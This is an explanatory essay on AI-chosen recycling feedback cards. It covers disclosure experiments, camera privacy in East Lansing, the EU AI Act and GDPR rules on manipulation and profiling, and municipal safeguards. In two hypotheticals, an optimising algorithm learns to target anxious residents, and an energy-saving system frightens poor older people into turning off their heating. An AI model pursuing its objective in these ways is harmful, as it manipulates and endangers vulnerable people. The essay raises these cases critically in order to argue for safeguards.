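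Hendrik Bruns and colleagues published one of the more relevant experiments in 2018. They gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each and let them donate any of it to a fund that buys EU carbon permits and retires them, so that polluters can't use them. Students gave an average of €1.82 when they had to type in an amount, and €2.95 when the screen offered a default of €8. With the same default, they gave €3.04 when warned that it might influence them, €2.92 when told that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, and €2.85 when told both.

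Disclosing the purpose therefore made no visible difference, but only about 40 students saw each version that mentioned it. Even for the warning, which 162 students saw, the published figures don't rule out that it cut the default's effect by nearly half.

Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, found few cases in which disclosing a nudge weakened it. In one experiment on charitable giving, disclosing a default reduced the share of people who donated from 62% to 50%. The results for social norms are more relevant to recycling cards. Disclosure did not change the effect of a norm about healthy snacks or one about giving to charity, but it weakened a norm that encouraged people to choose a riskier lottery. Perhaps people resist a disclosed nudge mainly when they doubt that its aim is good.

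One reason Michaelsen gives for being careful with these null results is that many people don't take in the disclosure, so it can hardly change what they do. In several studies, about half of participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about it. In one pair of studies, about a third noticed that an option had been ticked for them, and this rose to just under 60% when a message pointed it out.

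Disclosure can also act as a nudge. In one experiment, a disclosure message on its own had a larger effect than the default it was meant to reveal. A postcard line such as "We send these cards to encourage careful recycling" is also a request to recycle carefully, so it might offset any resistance it causes.

In some of the experiments, people thought less of whoever had nudged them when they learned about the nudge afterwards. Telling them in advance did not have this effect in the studies that tested it. A city therefore has a practical as well as a moral reason to be open from the start.

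### What to disclose

A city could disclose that it is trying to influence residents, what it wants them to do, or which data it used to choose the household and the message. Michaelsen suggests that people need at least the first two facts to protect themselves from manipulation. A postcard that asks a resident to stop bagging their recycling makes both obvious.

The photograph also discloses some of the data, since the resident can see that a camera recorded their plastic bag, but it wouldn't disclose that software had chosen the emotional version of the card for that address. To disclose this, the city could add, "We chose this wording because reminders have worked better on your household than instructions." Many residents would find that unsettling, and a city that would be embarrassed to print the sentence should reconsider the method. The experiments on defaults are a poor guide to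 how residents would respond, because participants were told about an influence and its purpose, but not about a prediction concerning them personally.

People may care less about whether an AI wrote the text. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some messages were labelled as written by an AI, some as written by a human expert, and some had no label. Most people believed the labels, but the messages changed opinions by similar amounts in every group. The researchers measured opinions after a single message, so the result doesn't show whether households would keep following weekly advice they knew came from an AI.

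### What a recycling cart reveals

Disclosure does little for someone who objects to the data collection itself. NewsNation's *Recycling trucks with AI-powered cameras raise privacy concerns* (2024) quotes Sarah Powazek, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, who said of the East Lansing project that "trash is really personal". She pointed out that discarded financial records could lead to identity theft, and that rubbish shows how people live. A recycling cart might contain a bank letter, a medicine box, a political leaflet or a large number of wine bottles. A camera that records every weekly collection takes 52 photographs a year, which together may reveal more than any single one.

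In East Lansing, the cameras tagged each image with a street address and sent it for analysis. According to The Recycling Partnership, everything except the contamination was then blurred on the postcard. Blurring protects residents' privacy from housemates and postal workers who might see the card, but the software still has to examine the unblurred original to find what to blur. A safer system would analyse the image on the truck, keep only the part showing the plastic bag, and delete the rest.

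Even without photographs of the load, such a system would reveal information about a household's habits. The project also recorded whether each household put out its cart, and used these records to place 26.6% of the city's households on a mailing list for low users. A similar list covering the past few weeks would help a burglar find empty houses.

Cliff Walls, the city's environmental sustainability manager, responded to the privacy concerns by saying that the city had been open with residents and had vetted AI companies to make sure they didn't sell information. Vetting is a sensible precaution against selling the images, but hackers could still steal them, an employee could look up a neighbour, or the police could ask for them. Deleting the images early would reduce all of these risks.

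Asking residents for permission wouldn't solve the problem either. Most households can't choose another recycling collection, so refusing the camera might mean losing the service or driving to a depot. One person also can't consent for a housemate, or for a visitor who drops an envelope in the cart. East Lansing surveyed residents a year after the main trial, but approval from those who replied doesn't cover the other residents.

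Cities provide many services without individual consent, and a recycling camera could be justified in the same way. But the city would then have to show that the benefits are worth the intrusion, the test Powazek proposes. If residents had no real chance to refuse, a consent form would only hide the fact that the city had decided for them.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

East Lansing is outside the European Union, but the EU's AI Act has unusually detailed rules on manipulation. Its first bans took effect in February 2025. In July 2026 the "Digital Omnibus on AI" amended the Act, postponing some rules for high-risk systems and banning AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The wording of the two bans on manipulation did not change, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the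 AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a use of AI only if all of these are true:

1. The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. This leads someone to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
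4. The result causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies only if the AI system itself uses the technique. If software only recognises a plastic bag and an official writes a dishonest card about it, the deception is probably not the AI system's. The ban applies more clearly when a language model writes the card or an algorithm chooses it.

It is also not entirely clear whether a technique that software finds by trial and error is "purposefully" manipulative. For example, a bandit algorithm might learn that cards work best on evenings when users are anxious, although nobody programmed it to look for anxiety. The second condition could still be met, because it covers effects as well as aims and, according to the Act's preamble, nobody has to have intended the harm.

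Significant harm is the hardest condition for a recycling message to meet. A resident who stops using plastic bags because of an invented statistic suffers no serious harm, and neither does anyone else. The European Commission's *AI Act* page refers to guidelines from February 2025 that explain the bans with practical examples. The guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and they distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. They don't bind the courts, but even a broad reading of harm would rarely include sorting waste more carefully.

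Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a vulnerability due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", again if the aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It doesn't require deception or a hidden technique, so a truthful message can violate it.

Suppose an energy-saving system learns that older people on low incomes react strongly to warnings about heating bills. It sends them accurate but frightening messages throughout January, and some of them turn off the heating and become ill. This could well breach the ban. An algorithm rewarded for reducing energy use would also score this as a success, so the designers would need to monitor indoor temperatures or limit the savings it could encourage.

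Other parts of the Act require disclosure. A chatbot that gives energy advice must make clear that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that generative AI providers must also mark their systems' output, including text, in a machine-readable format. Since 2 December, this requirement has applied to systems that were on the market before August. The mark helps software detect AI-written text, but a resident reading a printed postcard would not see it.

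### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to much more ordinary messages because it doesn't require significant harm. It covers information about an identifiable person, which will usually include a photograph of rubbish linked to a home address. The July 2026 amendments did not change the GDPR, but *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes changes to it that the Commission proposed in its wider package of November 2025.

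Under the GDPR, profiling means using automated processing to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely behaviour. Predicting who will respond to guilt is profiling, though recording one plastic bag in a household's cart hardly is. The Recycling Partnership reported that its cards worked best on households with moderate to high education and income. A European city that used this pattern to choose who receives cards would be profiling residents, even if it never inspected their carts.

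The GDPR doesn't always require consent to process personal data. A public body can often rely instead on needing the data for a task the law gives it, such as managing waste. The regulation's preamble discourages relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially between an individual and a public authority. The body must still tell people what data it collects and why, and collect no more than it needs.

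When a city relies on a public task as its legal basis for processing residents' data, including profiling, residents can object for reasons connected with their own situation. The city must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. The right is stronger against direct marketing. If an energy company profiles a customer to sell a green tariff and the customer objects, the company must stop, whatever its reasons.

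Stricter rules apply when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Sending a postcard is unlikely to count as such a decision, but issuing an automatic fine might. Central Okanagan's postcards turned into warnings about fines, so a European city that followed its example would need to have a person decide the penalty. Health data also have extra protection, which could cover a photograph of a medicine box or a guess about someone's anxiety based on their phone use.

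The table applies these rules to the photograph, invented statistic and timed message from the earlier example, and to the heating campaign.

| Message | Ban on manipulation, 5(1)(a) | Ban on exploiting vulnerability, 5(1)(b) | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful photograph of a plastic bag | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with a legal basis, notice and limited data |
| Invented statistic about the neighbours | Deceptive, but probably allowed because it causes no significant harm | Allowed | Mostly concerns how the city chose the recipient |
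| Photograph timed for an anxious evening | Possibly manipulative, but probably allowed for the same reason | Probably allowed, unless the anxiety is due to a disability | Probably unlawful without explicit consent |
| Frightening heating messages to poor older people | Possibly banned | Probably banned if illness is a likely result | Profiling that would be hard to justify |

The invented statistic is the clearest example of a message that is wrong but may be lawful under both sets of rules. The GDPR requires a city to keep accurate data about the resident, but a made-up figure about the whole street isn't data about that resident. EU consumer law bans misleading commercial practices, so it could stop an energy company from using the same statistic to sell a tariff, but a city's recycling card doesn't sell anything, so the ban may not apply. National rules on honest administration might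 still prohibit the message. Either way, a city shouldn't conclude that a message is acceptable just because the AI Act allows it.

The timed message is different because the objectionable part is the use of data. The AI Act's list of vulnerabilities doesn't include a bad mood, and the resulting behaviour is harmless. Data protection law is therefore the better defence, since it can stop the city from inferring the mood.

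### Household waste in American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR or of the EU's ban on manipulative AI. Its best-known rule on household rubbish comes from a criminal case, *California v. Greenwood* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that police need no warrant to search rubbish left at the kerb, because people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The federal constitution therefore gives East Lansing's residents little protection from a camera on a recycling truck.

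Some states give more protection. Washington's supreme court held in 1990 that the state constitution protects household rubbish from warrantless police searches. In 2016 a county judge relied on that constitution to stop Seattle's collectors from enforcing a ban on throwing away food by searching bins without a warrant. Tacoma is also in Washington, so its camera pilot could face a similar challenge, but the pilot concerns recycling and has no penalties.

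These cases concern whether a government may look at the rubbish, whereas the GDPR also governs what happens to the information afterwards. A European resident can object to a profile built from lawfully collected images. In most of the United States, a resident with the same complaint would have to rely on the city's policy or its contract with the camera company, so the terms of that contract matter more there.

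### Practical safeguards

Because the law leaves gaps on both continents, a city needs its own rules. The most useful rules prevent a specific failure and are easy for an outsider to check.

False claims are the easiest to prevent. The city can block any message containing a number that doesn't come from its own records. Staff could also check photographs of a random sample of flagged loads each week, including some that the software classified with high confidence. The city should send a correction to any household that got a card by mistake.

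To avoid exploiting residents' weaknesses, the city should bar the software from inferring mood, health or financial stress, and restrict its inputs to a short list, such as past collections, local rules and preferred language. Banning these inferences is safer than trying to limit how the algorithm uses them. The city may still need to know that a resident is disabled so it can help with a heavy cart, but it should keep that record out of the messaging system.

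An opt-out protects people who find the cards intrusive. Residents should be able to stop the cards by scanning a code or making one phone call, without giving a reason. They should also be able to stop the city from storing images linked to their address, since some may dislike the camera more than the cards. The truck would still film the load, but the software could discard the image immediately. As with home energy reports, many people who dislike the cards may never opt out, so the city should ask a random sample of households whether they want the cards to continue.

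A permanent control group would show whether the messages still work. A city with 20,000 homes could randomly choose 1,000 to receive only the general leaflet and never the personal cards. If contamination varies between households by the 20 points assumed earlier, the city could measure the cards' effect to within about 1.3 percentage points. It would notice if a 3-point benefit had faded, and could then stop paying for the cards and cameras. Analysts should keep counting people who opt out as part of their original group, or the cards will look better because annoyed households have left.

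The cameras would also record the 1,000 households in the control group, which would lose privacy and get no feedback in return. The city can reduce this loss of privacy by keeping only a count of contaminants for these households and deleting the photographs.

Finally, the city should publish a record of what it sends. Residents who each get a different message can't compare them, and reporting only successes would repeat the publication bias that makes small nudge trials misleading. The record should include the wording of each message, the rule for choosing recipients, the data used, the number sent and the result compared with the control group. If a language model writes each card separately, the city could publish its instructions to the model and a random sample of cards, with addresses and personal details removed. Journalists or councillors could then check the statistics against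 the collection records.
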